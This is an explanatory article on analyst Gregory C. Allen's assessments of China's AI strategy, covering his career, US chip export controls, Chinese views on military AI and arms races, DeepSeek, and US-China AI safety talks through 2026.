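# Gregory C. Allen's analysis of China's AI strategy

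## Allen's career and the sources of his China analysis

Gregory C. Allen is an American policy analyst who writes about artificial intelligence, computer chips and China. He is known mainly for a 2019 report on what Chinese officials and companies think of AI, and for a series of reports since 2022 on export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. He worked first at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, then at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), and then at a larger think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He left in 2026 to run his own research firm.

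In December 2023 The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, described Allen as one of Washington's most influential analysts on chip controls. SEMICON Taiwan's 2026 speaker biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*, quotes *The Economist* as placing his work "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy". Speakers' biographies are promotional, but his record as a witness is easy to check. He testified on export controls before a commission that advises Congress on China in *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023). He later testified about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before a House committee in *DeepSeek* (2025), and appeared before a Senate subcommittee in *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).

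Some of this was timing, since Allen specialized in export controls shortly before a subject considered dull began to attract interest. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, joked to a CSIS audience that he used to glaze over when people brought the subject up, and said he doubted that anyone still did.

The US government did not always follow Allen's advice. He testified to the Senate on 2 December 2025. Later that month, Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reported that the president would let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell the H200, one of its stronger products, in China. Semafor cited Allen's testimony as the opposing view.

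### From Harvard to the Pentagon to CSIS

Allen took a bachelor's degree in political science at Washington University in St. Louis, then a joint degree in public policy and business at Harvard. Neither degree was in engineering or Chinese studies. The biography *Gregory C. Allen* from CNAS, his first think tank, lists earlier jobs at Samsung, the robot maker iRobot, the consultancy Avascent, the White House science office and the space company Blue Origin, where he ran market analysis and competitive strategy. That last job may be the best clue to his later approach. When he writes about chips, he tends to ask, as a market analyst would, who sells the part and how long a rival would need to copy it.

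Allen's first widely read work was *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which he wrote with Taniel Chan and published in 2017 through Harvard's Belfer Center. The two compared AI with earlier technologies that had changed warfare, such as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and asked what the American government should do about AI. China was not their main subject, but in 2018, before Allen had written much about Chinese analysts, a Chinese government think tank published a summary of the work.

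Allen was by then an adjunct fellow at CNAS. He made four trips to China for conferences and meetings in the second half of 2018, and drew on them for *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, the February 2019 report that established his reputation on the subject. When he left for the Pentagon that September, his CNAS colleague Paul Scharre singled out the report in a notice by Stevens (2019), *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*.

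The Pentagon had set up JAIC in June 2018 because it thought its use of AI was too slow and too scattered. The center was meant to get working AI to the armed forces across the whole department, so that each service did not have to solve the same problem alone with its own data. It began paying companies to build particular applications in 2020. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

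Allen joined as chief of strategy and communications and later became director of strategy and policy. In the second role, according to CSIS (2022), he oversaw how the Defense Department's AI strategy was written and carried out. He also pushed changes in hiring and training, helped build the department's processes for AI ethics, and led frequent talks with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. Most of the job concerned the American military. He learned there how hard it is for a large armed force to adopt commercial software. That experience is useful for judging Chinese plans to do the same, but it isn't evidence of how those plans are going.

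CSIS hired Allen in April 2022 to head its new AI Governance Project. Within a year he was directing a bigger unit, the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, later called the Wadhwani AI Center. *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which he published at CSIS in October 2022, explains the chip controls that the Biden administration had issued days earlier. He published *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* there in 2024. He was still the center's director in August 2025 but had become its senior adviser by December. In April 2026 he announced that he was leaving in an episode of the podcast he had founded, CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. Aalok Mehta, by then the center's director, took over as host. Allen's new firm, Decision Tree Research, studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. He writes its newsletter and hosts another podcast.

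Allen's public writing on China falls into two periods with a gap between them. Up to 2019, he wrote mostly about ideas and intentions. After leaving government in 2022, he turned to hardware, and readers need to know some terms to follow that work.

### Chips, machines and lists

Training and running an AI model requires a huge number of simple multiplications. An AI chip is a processor built to do many of these at the same time, whereas an ordinary computer processor works quickly through a few complicated tasks. Developers link thousands of AI chips to train a large model, so how fast the chips pass data to one another matters as well as how fast each one runs. Allen told The Wire China that the chips covered by the October 2022 rules made up about one percent of world semiconductor sales.

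A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, and a smaller number means a more advanced process. The number once matched the size of a real feature on the chip but is now closer to a brand name. A more advanced node still fits more transistors into the same space and gets more computing out of the same electricity. Allen dates the first 7 nm chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to July 2022. TSMC of Taiwan had moved on to 5 nm two years earlier.

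Designing a chip and making one are separate businesses. Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them. TSMC buys its manufacturing equipment from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese firms. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern with light. Deposition machines lay down very thin films of material and etching machines cut parts of them away, over and over. Inspection machines look for faults. All these machines need spare parts and servicing for as long as they run.

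Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and as of late 2023 no one had ever sold one to China. ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for much of the optics. Allen believed that Zeiss had promised ASML exclusivity and so could not lawfully make lenses for a Chinese competitor. Analysts call a step like this a chokepoint because a few firms or countries control it and others cannot easily replace them.

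The United States uses export controls to close off such steps. For years it mostly did so by restricting sales to particular organisations. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and anyone who wants to send listed goods to one of them needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs AI chips, has been on the list since 2019. But a company on the list can try to buy through one that is not. With a control on a whole country, the seller no longer has to find out who the customer really is. The October 2022 rules applied to China as a whole for advanced AI chips and some of the equipment, which Allen regarded as one of the sharpest breaks with earlier policy.

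### What he could see from each post

In his 2018 conversations, Allen could hear which American moves worried Chinese officials and executives, and compare what they told him with what their government published. He could not have done this by reading documents in Washington. But hosts decide whom a visitor meets, and people choose their words for a foreign guest. Conference remarks cannot establish what China's top leaders believe. And if a Chinese expert in late 2018 described AI and war much as Allen would have, the expert may have reached that view independently or may have taken it from the summary of Allen's own report.

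In official talks, Allen met people with the authority to speak for their government, including representatives of the Chinese military. Their authority makes what they said, and what they refused to discuss, worth knowing, but it also made them less candid. Allen and his counterparts all had positions to defend, and outsiders have no transcript to check his account against.

At CSIS, Allen talked to companies that sell chipmaking machines, which know their Chinese customers better than most governments do. He told The Wire China that several privately called Chinese equipment orders "non-market demand," meaning that the buyers were stocking up with state money before they had any clear plan for selling chips at a profit. Such companies earn a large share of their revenue in China, so they have good reason to say that export controls hurt them and will not work. This remark deserves more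 trust than most because it goes against their interest. If Chinese customers had bought early, some of the sales that the companies might later say they lost to the controls were sales they had already made.

Trade data provide a check on such talk. Customs records show roughly what kinds of machine crossed a border, when, from where and at what price, and it is hard to hide a burst of buying ahead of a new rule. They do not show whether a machine is running or which process node it serves, and they are weakest on small items. Allen pointed out that it is fairly easy to learn which factory received a massive machine, but considerably harder to know whether a spare part ended up where the contract said it would. This matters because part of the case for the 2022 controls depended on spare parts.

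Allen also relies on what Chinese companies say in public. Tencent, which runs China's biggest messaging service, said in 2023 that it had enough Nvidia chips for several years. In August 2025, Allen argued against selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China partly because all the best Chinese AI companies said it would help them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A customer's eagerness is decent evidence that a product is useful. Allen has treated manufacturers' promises, which are less reliable, with more caution. When The Wire China asked what share of its chipmaking equipment China could produce by itself, he went through the machines by type instead of giving a single figure. He said the Chinese firm AMEC was "claiming" it would supply all the deposition and etching equipment needed for memory chips, perhaps with foreign parts, and he thought that was years away. He guessed that extreme ultraviolet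 lithography would take a decade or more.

None of this helped him much in predicting American politics. In the same interview, he said he did not expect a Republican administration in 2025 to retreat on the controls, because so few Republican leaders wanted them loosened. That was a fair reading of the party in December 2023, but President Trump then lifted the restrictions on the H20 and later permitted the H200.

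### Who paid, and the accusation against Nvidia

The US government has paid for some of Allen's work, even outside his years at the Pentagon. The 2017 Belfer study was done for IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence services. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported the October 2022 report. Schmidt was not neutral on the question, having chaired a federal commission on AI and national security that recommended tighter limits on the sale of chipmaking equipment to China in 2021. The Wadhwani center is named after and funded by Romesh Wadhwani, an American software entrepreneur whose companies sell AI products to businesses.

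CSIS takes no institutional positions on policy, and Allen opened his testimony to Congress by saying that the views in it were his own. No evidence has come out that a donor shaped his conclusions. They also don't read like advocacy for any particular interest. In 2023 he told interviewers that the first Trump administration and, to a lesser degree, the Biden administration had frightened China into replacing American suppliers while still selling it much of the equipment it needed to do so. His independence now is harder to judge from outside. His biography for SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry trade show where he spoke in September 2026, calls Decision Tree Research independent and lists no clients.

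Companies that sell to China have the most to lose from Allen's advice, and Nvidia is the largest of them. *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, a November 2025 opinion piece in The American Conservative, mentions in one sentence an accusation that Nvidia tried to sideline Allen in 2023. The writer, who supports the export controls, does not name the accuser, describe what Nvidia allegedly did, or include the company's response to the accusation. The piece gives more detail about the writer's own dealings with Nvidia, which were ordinary lobbying and much less serious than trying to push someone out of a job. After an article on chip smuggling, Nvidia representatives asked for a meeting and insisted that not a single chip had been diverted.

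The accusation is therefore unproven. Whatever happened in 2023, Allen was still running the center two years later and arguing in public about Nvidia's sales. In August 2025 he argued that Nvidia had benefited from the policy it disliked, because without the Entity List and the controls that followed, Huawei would by then have been a "much more significant threat to Nvidia".

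## What Chinese leaders think about AI and its dangers

Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019) lists sixteen judgments, the first six of which concern what Chinese leaders want from AI and what they fear about it. He admitted that it was presumptuous to generalize about a large leadership whose members hold different views, but did so because he thought prevailing American commentary on the subject was far from accurate.

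Allen wrote that Chinese leaders, including President Xi Jinping, regard a leading position in AI as critical to future military and economic power. His main source was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), the national AI strategy that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Its opening paragraphs describe AI as "a new focus of international competition" and as a way to protect national security. The government did not publish its total spending on the plan, but Allen estimated it at tens of billions of dollars. He noted that at least two regional governments had each promised 100 billion yuan, then about $14.7 billion. These promises show at least that local officials knew Beijing wanted them to support AI.

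Xi spoke about AI himself in October 2018, at a study session of the Politburo, the group of officials at the top of the Communist Party. The Politburo reserves these sessions for high-priority matters on which it wants to hear from outside experts. Xi said that China had to be at the forefront of AI theory and control the core technologies itself. These remarks lead to Allen's second judgment, that the leadership wanted to lead the world in AI and depend less on foreign technology, including chips. The speech is some of the best evidence Allen had, because Xi was addressing the people who run the country, but the public knows only the remarks that the authorities chose to release.

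### Officials who fear an arms race

Third, Allen judged that Chinese officials had begun to voice concern about an AI arms race. In July 2018 Fu Ying, vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, told a large international conference in Beijing that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed AI posed a threat to mankind. She wanted countries to cooperate before the threat arrived.

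In private, Allen heard more specific fears. One official told him that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", since a state may attack more readily if it can send machines instead of soldiers. Others worried that, because armies have few shared norms for how autonomous systems should behave, one side could misread the other's machines and start a fight that neither government wanted. A senior scholar at a think tank of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, favoured "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He thought such control would be unusually hard because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor.

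These speakers were used to dealing with foreigners. Fu Ying is a former ambassador to Britain, and Allen's own footnote describes her as important in advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences. Most of the others are anonymous, so nobody can look up what they wrote for Chinese readers. A September 2018 white paper is better evidence, because in it a Chinese government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, urged its own government to avoid AI arms races. The AIDP calls for international cooperation on AI rules and does not mention arms races.

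Nobody in Allen's account listed surveillance among the dangers. A general of the People's Armed Police boasted to a conference that big data and AI had helped intercept 1,200 terrorist organisations in Xinjiang, where the state uses AI surveillance to persecute the Uighurs. A think tank scholar told Allen that he looked forward to a world where nobody could commit a crime without getting caught.

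### Weapons, laboratories and the leapfrog theory

In his fourth judgment, Allen wrote that most of China's leaders considered greater military use of AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. In October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong told the Xiangshan Forum, a military conference in Beijing, that China aimed to narrow the gap with the most advanced militaries by exploiting a revolution in "intelligent technology". Ding worked for the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Chinese officers use the word "intelligentized" for the kind of warfare they expect to replace today's, which relies on networked computers and precision weapons.

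The next day, Zeng Yi, a senior executive at NORINCO, China's third-largest arms company, told the forum, "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." He expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025 and thought an "AI cluster" might replace humans at the centre of military command. (Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* describes a different Zeng Yi, an AI researcher who discussed safety in Washington in 2026.)

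Allen heard Zeng's speech in person and took down the interpreters' English. In his 2023 testimony, Allen added that the transcript released afterwards left out Zeng's speech and his participation, probably because censors did not want the speech in public. The omission suggests that the speech embarrassed someone, but it doesn't show that Zeng was describing policy. As an arms executive, he had an interest in telling generals that a new kind of weapon was inevitable. Allen still used the speech in 2023 as his leading example of a Chinese strategy that goes beyond human supervision on the battlefield.

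Allen also cited weapons already on the market. The Chinese company Ziyan had sold the United Arab Emirates its Blowfish A2, a 38 kg drone available with missiles or machine guns. Ziyan advertised that the drone could carry out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously. Allen wrote in his February 2019 report that the company was also negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in November 2019. The year should be 2018, when the news article he cited was published, but he repeated the error in 2023. He did correct a more important claim by then. In 2019 he wrote that Chinese firms were selling drones "with significant amounts of combat autonomy"; by 2023 he wrote only that the drones "advertise" it. The new wording is better because a manufacturer can call a drone autonomous when it only flies to a set point by itself.

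Fifth, Allen judged that two new military research centres in Beijing together made up one of the largest and fastest-growing government AI research efforts in the world. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA, established them in early 2018, one for unmanned systems and one for AI, and each had more than 100 research staff within about a year. By comparison, SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, employed about 600 researchers. Staff numbers don't measure results, but the PLA clearly intends to use AI if it is hiring 200 researchers.

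In his sixth judgment, Allen explained that the PLA might expect to gain more from AI than the American military would because of "leapfrog development," which means skipping a stage of technology. Countries with few landlines, for example, adopted mobile phones quickly because they had no old network to protect. The United States has aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft, and companies and politicians that depend on them. A Chinese scholar told Allen that Washington would therefore spend too much on maintaining these old systems and too little on the new ones that make them vulnerable. China was investing in cheap, long-range robot submarines that could threaten carriers.

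The theory is plausible, but Allen overstated the documentary support for it. He wrote that the AIDP identifies AI as a historic opportunity for leapfrogging in national security. The sentence he quotes in his notes mentions national security, but it pairs leapfrogging with the competitiveness of the whole country. He also softened his claims between 2019 and 2023 without explaining why. In 2019 he wrote that "China's government sees" AI this way and that AI "will be easier" for China to adopt. In 2023 he attributed the view to "some leaders in China's government" and wrote that AI "could be" easier to adopt.

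### Whether the worry is sincere

Chinese officials were lamenting an arms race while their country took part in it. Allen did not treat this as proof of bad faith. "Lamenting arms race dynamics while aggressively participating in them" is common in the history of international relations, he wrote. A government that fears a rival's weapons may build its own because of that fear. China's drones and laboratories therefore can't show whether its officials' concern is sincere, since China would build them either way. To judge that, Allen needed to look for behaviour that a worried government would avoid.

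Allen's best candidate was the position paper that China submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018. China backed a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. To count, a weapon had to operate without any human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of the target, and learn and expand its abilities in ways that people did not expect. Hardly any army would want to buy such a weapon. In his CNAS report, Allen calls the definition bizarrely narrow and the proposed ban unnecessary and useless. In his view, China won favourable press for backing restrictions and could still develop the weapons it wanted without hypocrisy.

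This argument is strong as a reading of the paper but weaker as evidence about Chinese leaders' fears about AI. States at arms talks often draft definitions that exempt their own programmes, even when they would welcome limits on everyone else. The paper shows that China would not give up useful autonomous weapons on its own, but not whether the people who talked to Allen about accidental war meant what they said.

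Allen later changed his argument. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by CSIS in May 2022, he stressed that China's UN papers of 2016 and 2018 had supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. He then asked why Chinese companies were building and exporting weapons that they advertised as autonomous, and treated this as a gap between China's words and actions. His 2019 argument is better, because if China's definition of autonomous weapons was as narrow as he said then, the Blowfish A2 falls outside the ban China supported and selling it doesn't contradict China's position.

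Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA whose work Allen cited, analysed the same paper in April 2018. She called China's position "strategic ambiguity", pointing out that Chinese diplomats had limited the proposed ban to use and that the Chinese air force had publicized a contest for drone swarms on the same day. The phrase means that China was keeping its options open, not necessarily that anyone was lying. Her broader work relied heavily on what the PLA publishes for itself. In one such text, from 2016, the Central Military Commission's joint operations command centre argued that the victory of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over a human champion at the board game Go had shown AI's enormous potential in combat command. This text supports part of Zeng Yi's forecast better than his own speech does.

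Allen also thought that Chinese AI researchers cared less about autonomous weapons than Western ones did, though he conceded that the evidence was limited. He cited a figure from *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a March 2018 study by Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford. Of the 3,462 researchers who had signed an open letter calling for a ban, only three worked at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. An open letter from an American nonprofit is a poor test of opinion in a country where signing one may be risky. Ding himself was more hopeful, concluding from Chinese books and reports that serious discussion of AI safety and ethics was emerging in China.

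Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later checked the claim that China cares less about AI risk. He told a Lawfare podcast that he kept hearing it without much support. His CSET report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which PLA officers and other defence experts described their own side's difficulties in developing and fielding AI. Experts writing for colleagues have less reason to reassure Americans, but they can still be wrong or speak only for themselves. Allen also warned in 2023 that Chinese military publications may exaggerate the PLA's strength.

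### The talks the PLA refused

Allen's most important evidence after 2019 came from his time in government. While he directed strategy and policy at the JAIC, the Pentagon twice asked the PLA for talks on reducing the risks of military AI. Both times, he wrote in 2022, the PLA kept the subject off the agenda. The request was not classified, but the US government had never publicly acknowledged it. In 2023 he added that at the 2021 Defense Policy Coordination Talks he had presented American efforts to prevent AI from causing unintended attacks or escalation, and that the Chinese side had refused to discuss the subject.

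He was thinking of an accident in which a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI wrongly reports an American surprise attack, and the PLA then strikes in what it believes is retaliation. The Pentagon could not prevent this by testing its own systems, however carefully. Chinese diplomats couldn't do much about it either, because the PLA belongs to the Communist Party and not to the government, which limits the Foreign Ministry's authority to speak for it.

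Allen argued that the PLA refused to talk because it had little to gain. The United States already published a good deal about its own safety efforts, and China already earned praise by calling for dialogue. A PLA colonel had done so in *The New York Times* in 2020, and Fu Ying had published similar appeals. But this explanation works equally well whether the PLA worries about accidents or ignores them. A military that thinks its testing is poor also has a reason to hide it. Allen acknowledged that the United States knew very little about how the PLA tests its AI or how seriously it takes ethics.

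### Official talks since 2024

Allen ended the 2022 article by saying that China was "the one refusing to talk". That no longer described the whole Chinese government by May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. Years of unofficial meetings between experts had prepared for the talks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The talks had little substance. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* criticizes Beijing for sending Foreign Ministry staff without technical backgrounds to the Biden-era talks. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes.

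In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* welcomes the agreement but says nuclear weapons are probably a special case, because neither government would willingly give up the advantages of AI elsewhere in its armed forces. Official talks on AI lapsed after the agreement and did not resume until 2026.

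US-China talks on AI resumed under President Trump. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to help keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The first session took place in September within the two countries' trade negotiations, the Chinese commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described these as steps forward without a major breakthrough.

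In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge covers much more than nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and its scope depends heavily on what counts as "major". A small armed drone could choose its own target without either government considering that a major action.

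Xi leads the party that commands the PLA, so a promise from him should bind the PLA in a way a diplomat's would not. But trade and finance officials have conducted much of the new dialogue. In 2021 Allen asked for PLA officers to discuss AI accidents with the Pentagon, and the published accounts don't mention any such discussions.

### Losing control of advanced AI

Allen's 2019 report mostly discusses dangers that concern states, namely escalation, misperception, arms races and attacks on computer systems. Another fear is that developers could lose control of an advanced AI system that pursues goals they did not intend. Fu Ying could have been including this when she spoke of a threat to mankind, but Allen took her to mean a shared threat to international security.

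Allen has said little since about whether Chinese leaders fear losing control. He did not raise the subject in his Senate testimony in December 2025. In February 2026 he devoted an episode of the AI Policy Podcast to the *International AI Safety Report*, with two of its writers as guests. They discussed what advanced models can do, the risks and the technical safeguards, rather than Chinese opinion.

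There was Chinese material to work with by then. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference that same month, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In September Xi said at the White House that AI must remain "always under human control", while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times's *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both Chinese speakers were again addressing foreigners. Rules for Chinese companies are harder to dismiss as a performance. *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, discusses national standards that name loss of control as a risk and mandatory testing of consumer AI products before release. Allen had faulted the 2018 UN paper because China gave up nothing for it. Mandatory tests do take developers' time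 and money, though a test for consumer products need not look for loss of control.

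## How strong Allen judged Chinese AI to be, and what followed

The other ten judgments in Allen's CNAS report are about how strong Chinese AI was in early 2019 and would become. China's national AI strategy aimed to reach the world's "first echelon" by 2020, and Allen found that Chinese leaders thought they had reached it by mid-2018. In July 2018, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University presented a study in Beijing that described AI as a race of "two giants", China and the United States. China came first in AI papers, highly cited papers, patents and venture capital investment, and second in the number of AI companies and specialists.

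Allen agreed with the ranking but pointed out how much of this success depended on foreigners. More than half of China's AI papers came from international teams. DJI, a Chinese company with 74 percent of the world market for consumer drones, wrote its flight software in Palo Alto, California, and American parts made up about 35 percent of its material costs.

He also thought commercial success would strengthen the Chinese state. SenseTime sold much the same facial recognition technology to businesses and to the police. China's policy of military-civil fusion meant that its armed forces could use such commercial technology too. In 2018 the government named SenseTime and four other companies "AI Champions". SenseTime executives told Allen that the title was partly a promise that state-owned enterprises would not compete with the five companies. He wrote that in return the companies cooperated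 extensively with the security services, which Chinese law can compel them to do.

### Four weaknesses

The people Allen met in China worried most about top talent, technical standards, software and chips. Tsinghua's researchers counted 18,232 AI specialists in China and 28,536 in the United States. But China had only 977 top specialists, the eighth most in the world, while the United States had 5,518. Kai-Fu Lee, a leading investor in Chinese AI, argued that this hardly mattered, because applying known methods depends more on having many good engineers than a few brilliant ones. Many of the people Allen spoke to disagreed, and the education ministry was planning to train 5,000 more top students.

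A company whose patents are essential to a technical standard can earn money from everyone who uses the standard, as the American chip designer Qualcomm did with an early mobile phone network. Chinese companies held few such patents before they obtained hundreds for 5G, and China's government wanted to repeat this in AI.

China's weakness in software was in frameworks, the collections of ready-made code that developers use to build AI systems. None of the popular ones came from China. SenseTime had its own, called Parrots, but more than two years after its announcement, no computer scientist Allen met outside the company had heard of it.

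The danger of depending on foreign chips had become obvious in 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips and other parts. ZTE went from being profitable to nearly bankrupt.

### Why China would not stagnate like the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had also gathered Western technology by legal and illegal means, and it still fell further behind. Allen expected China to do better because it used foreign technology differently. Well into the 1980s, the Soviet Union gave its military priority for smuggled chipmaking equipment and cut itself off from world trade, so its industry never grew large enough to compete abroad. China put foreign technology into companies that had to find customers. Allen wrote that even when a state-owned Chinese company tried to steal American memory chip technology, its main aim was to compete in world markets. DeepSeek,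 which later did the most to raise foreign opinion of Chinese AI, fits this argument well because it grew out of a hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for trading.

But Chinese companies could benefit from world markets only while other countries let them. Allen thought Chinese leaders understood this and wanted to keep buying foreign technology while they worked to replace it. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that China had to learn from the ZTE "disaster". Indigenization, or replacing foreign technology with domestic products, was already working in phones. A 2011 study found that Chinese factories captured less than 2 percent of the value of an iPhone. Chinese companies later captured nearly half the value of Huawei's P9. Huawei had also designed one of the world's first two 7 nm phone processors, but needed TSMC to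 make it.

Allen's twelfth judgment, that national competition in AI outside the military would centre on chips, has held up best. AI companies had often gained an edge by collecting more data than their rivals, but data for one use may not help with another, as with health records and driverless cars. For some purposes, a computer can also generate its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games against itself and became far stronger than the version that had studied human games. Generating data this way takes even more computing power, so chips become the limit. Allen credited the researcher Tim Hwang with publishing the idea first. In December 2025, Allen told the Senate that analysts expected five American companies to invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026. The whole Apollo programme cost about $326 billion in today's money.

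### A forecast with a condition

Allen's main forecast covered the five years to early 2024. He thought China would probably secure "a defensible competitive advantage across many AI application markets" and at least narrow the gap with foreign companies in many kinds of chip. This would hold unless China had a major economic crisis or there was "some kind of major change in U.S. policy to increase competitiveness".

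US policy did change. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and issued the chip controls of October 2022. Strictly speaking, neither move fits Allen's description, because officials designed both to hold China back, not to make American companies more competitive. He was probably thinking of something like research funding, since he had written in the same report that American leaders had better tools for improving their own country's competitiveness than for influencing China's. Congress provided that kind of support too, in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidized American chip factories.

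On either reading, the condition failed before the five years were up, which makes the scoring uneven. Allen can attribute China's shortfalls to the failed condition, but China's successes count in his favour because they came after Washington had tried to make them harder to achieve.

His forecast about applications is hard to score because he did not say which markets he meant or how many, but "many" looks too generous. China already led in consumer drones when he wrote. The biggest new market of the next five years was for chatbots, which the American company OpenAI opened up with ChatGPT in late 2022. Chinese companies are strong at home, partly because their government keeps foreign rivals out. Abroad, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in January 2025, almost a year after Allen's deadline, but ChatGPT soon overtook it.

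### DeepSeek and the gap in models

In March 2025 CSIS published Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Allen rejected the claim that DeepSeek's results were propaganda, because American university researchers had already reproduced some of them. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Allen explained that this figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments. He also cited an outside estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.6 billion on servers.

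Allen was surprised that a Chinese laboratory had made discoveries at or near the frontier of AI research with a team that had apparently trained almost entirely in China. China ranked eighth for top talent in 2017, so it had either caught up quickly or never been as weak as the ranking suggested. The low cost did not surprise him, because AI developers everywhere had been getting more out of each chip every year.

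Some of DeepSeek's ability may have come from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another and gets much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Allen thought the evidence that DeepSeek had done this was quite strong, because its early models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT. But a model can also learn to say this from ChatGPT conversations that people have posted online, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

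His wider point doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek did it. If a model is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, AI may come to resemble a drug industry without patents, in which nobody can protect an investment. Hardly any company could then hold the defensible advantage he had forecast in 2019, unless it owned something rivals could not copy, such as a huge number of chips.

Allen judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which put China roughly half a year behind. He thought the United States could not realistically expect a lead of more than a year or two, even with very strict controls. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) went further, predicting that China would probably match American models within the year. But by January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States,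 according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

In a November newsletter, *AI* (2026), Parekh put the American lead at three to six months and growing towards nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper limit. These figures are rough because they depend on which tests one picks and which models companies have released. Still, the gap seems to have stayed at several months for nearly two years, well within Allen's limit.

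### Money and the manufacturing gap

Allen also warned in 2019 that Chinese AI might run short of money. Chinese startups had attracted 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI startups in 2017, compared with 38 percent for American ones, but the money had gone to far fewer companies, most of which had very high valuations and little profit. Several Chinese investors suspected a bubble. Layoffs in late 2018 had already pushed down office rents in Beijing's technology districts.

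Allen wrote only that a downturn could slow the industry, a claim too cautious to disprove. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money "has never been the problem" and that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips. But a hedge fund backed DeepSeek, and startups that relied on venture capital may have had more trouble getting money.

The gap in chip manufacturing did narrow at first. SMIC introduced 14 nm chips in 2019, five years after Intel and Samsung. According to Allen's 2025 report, it began making 7 nm chips in July 2021, about three years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips reached phones. Allen had earlier put SMIC's start at July 2022. Then progress slowed. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that SMIC's best mass-production process fits half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest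 chips.

Other parts of the industry did better. In his Senate testimony, Allen cited a 2024 review by the investment analysts Bernstein, who expected China to beat its official 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. His forecast that the gap would narrow for many kinds of chip was therefore about right.

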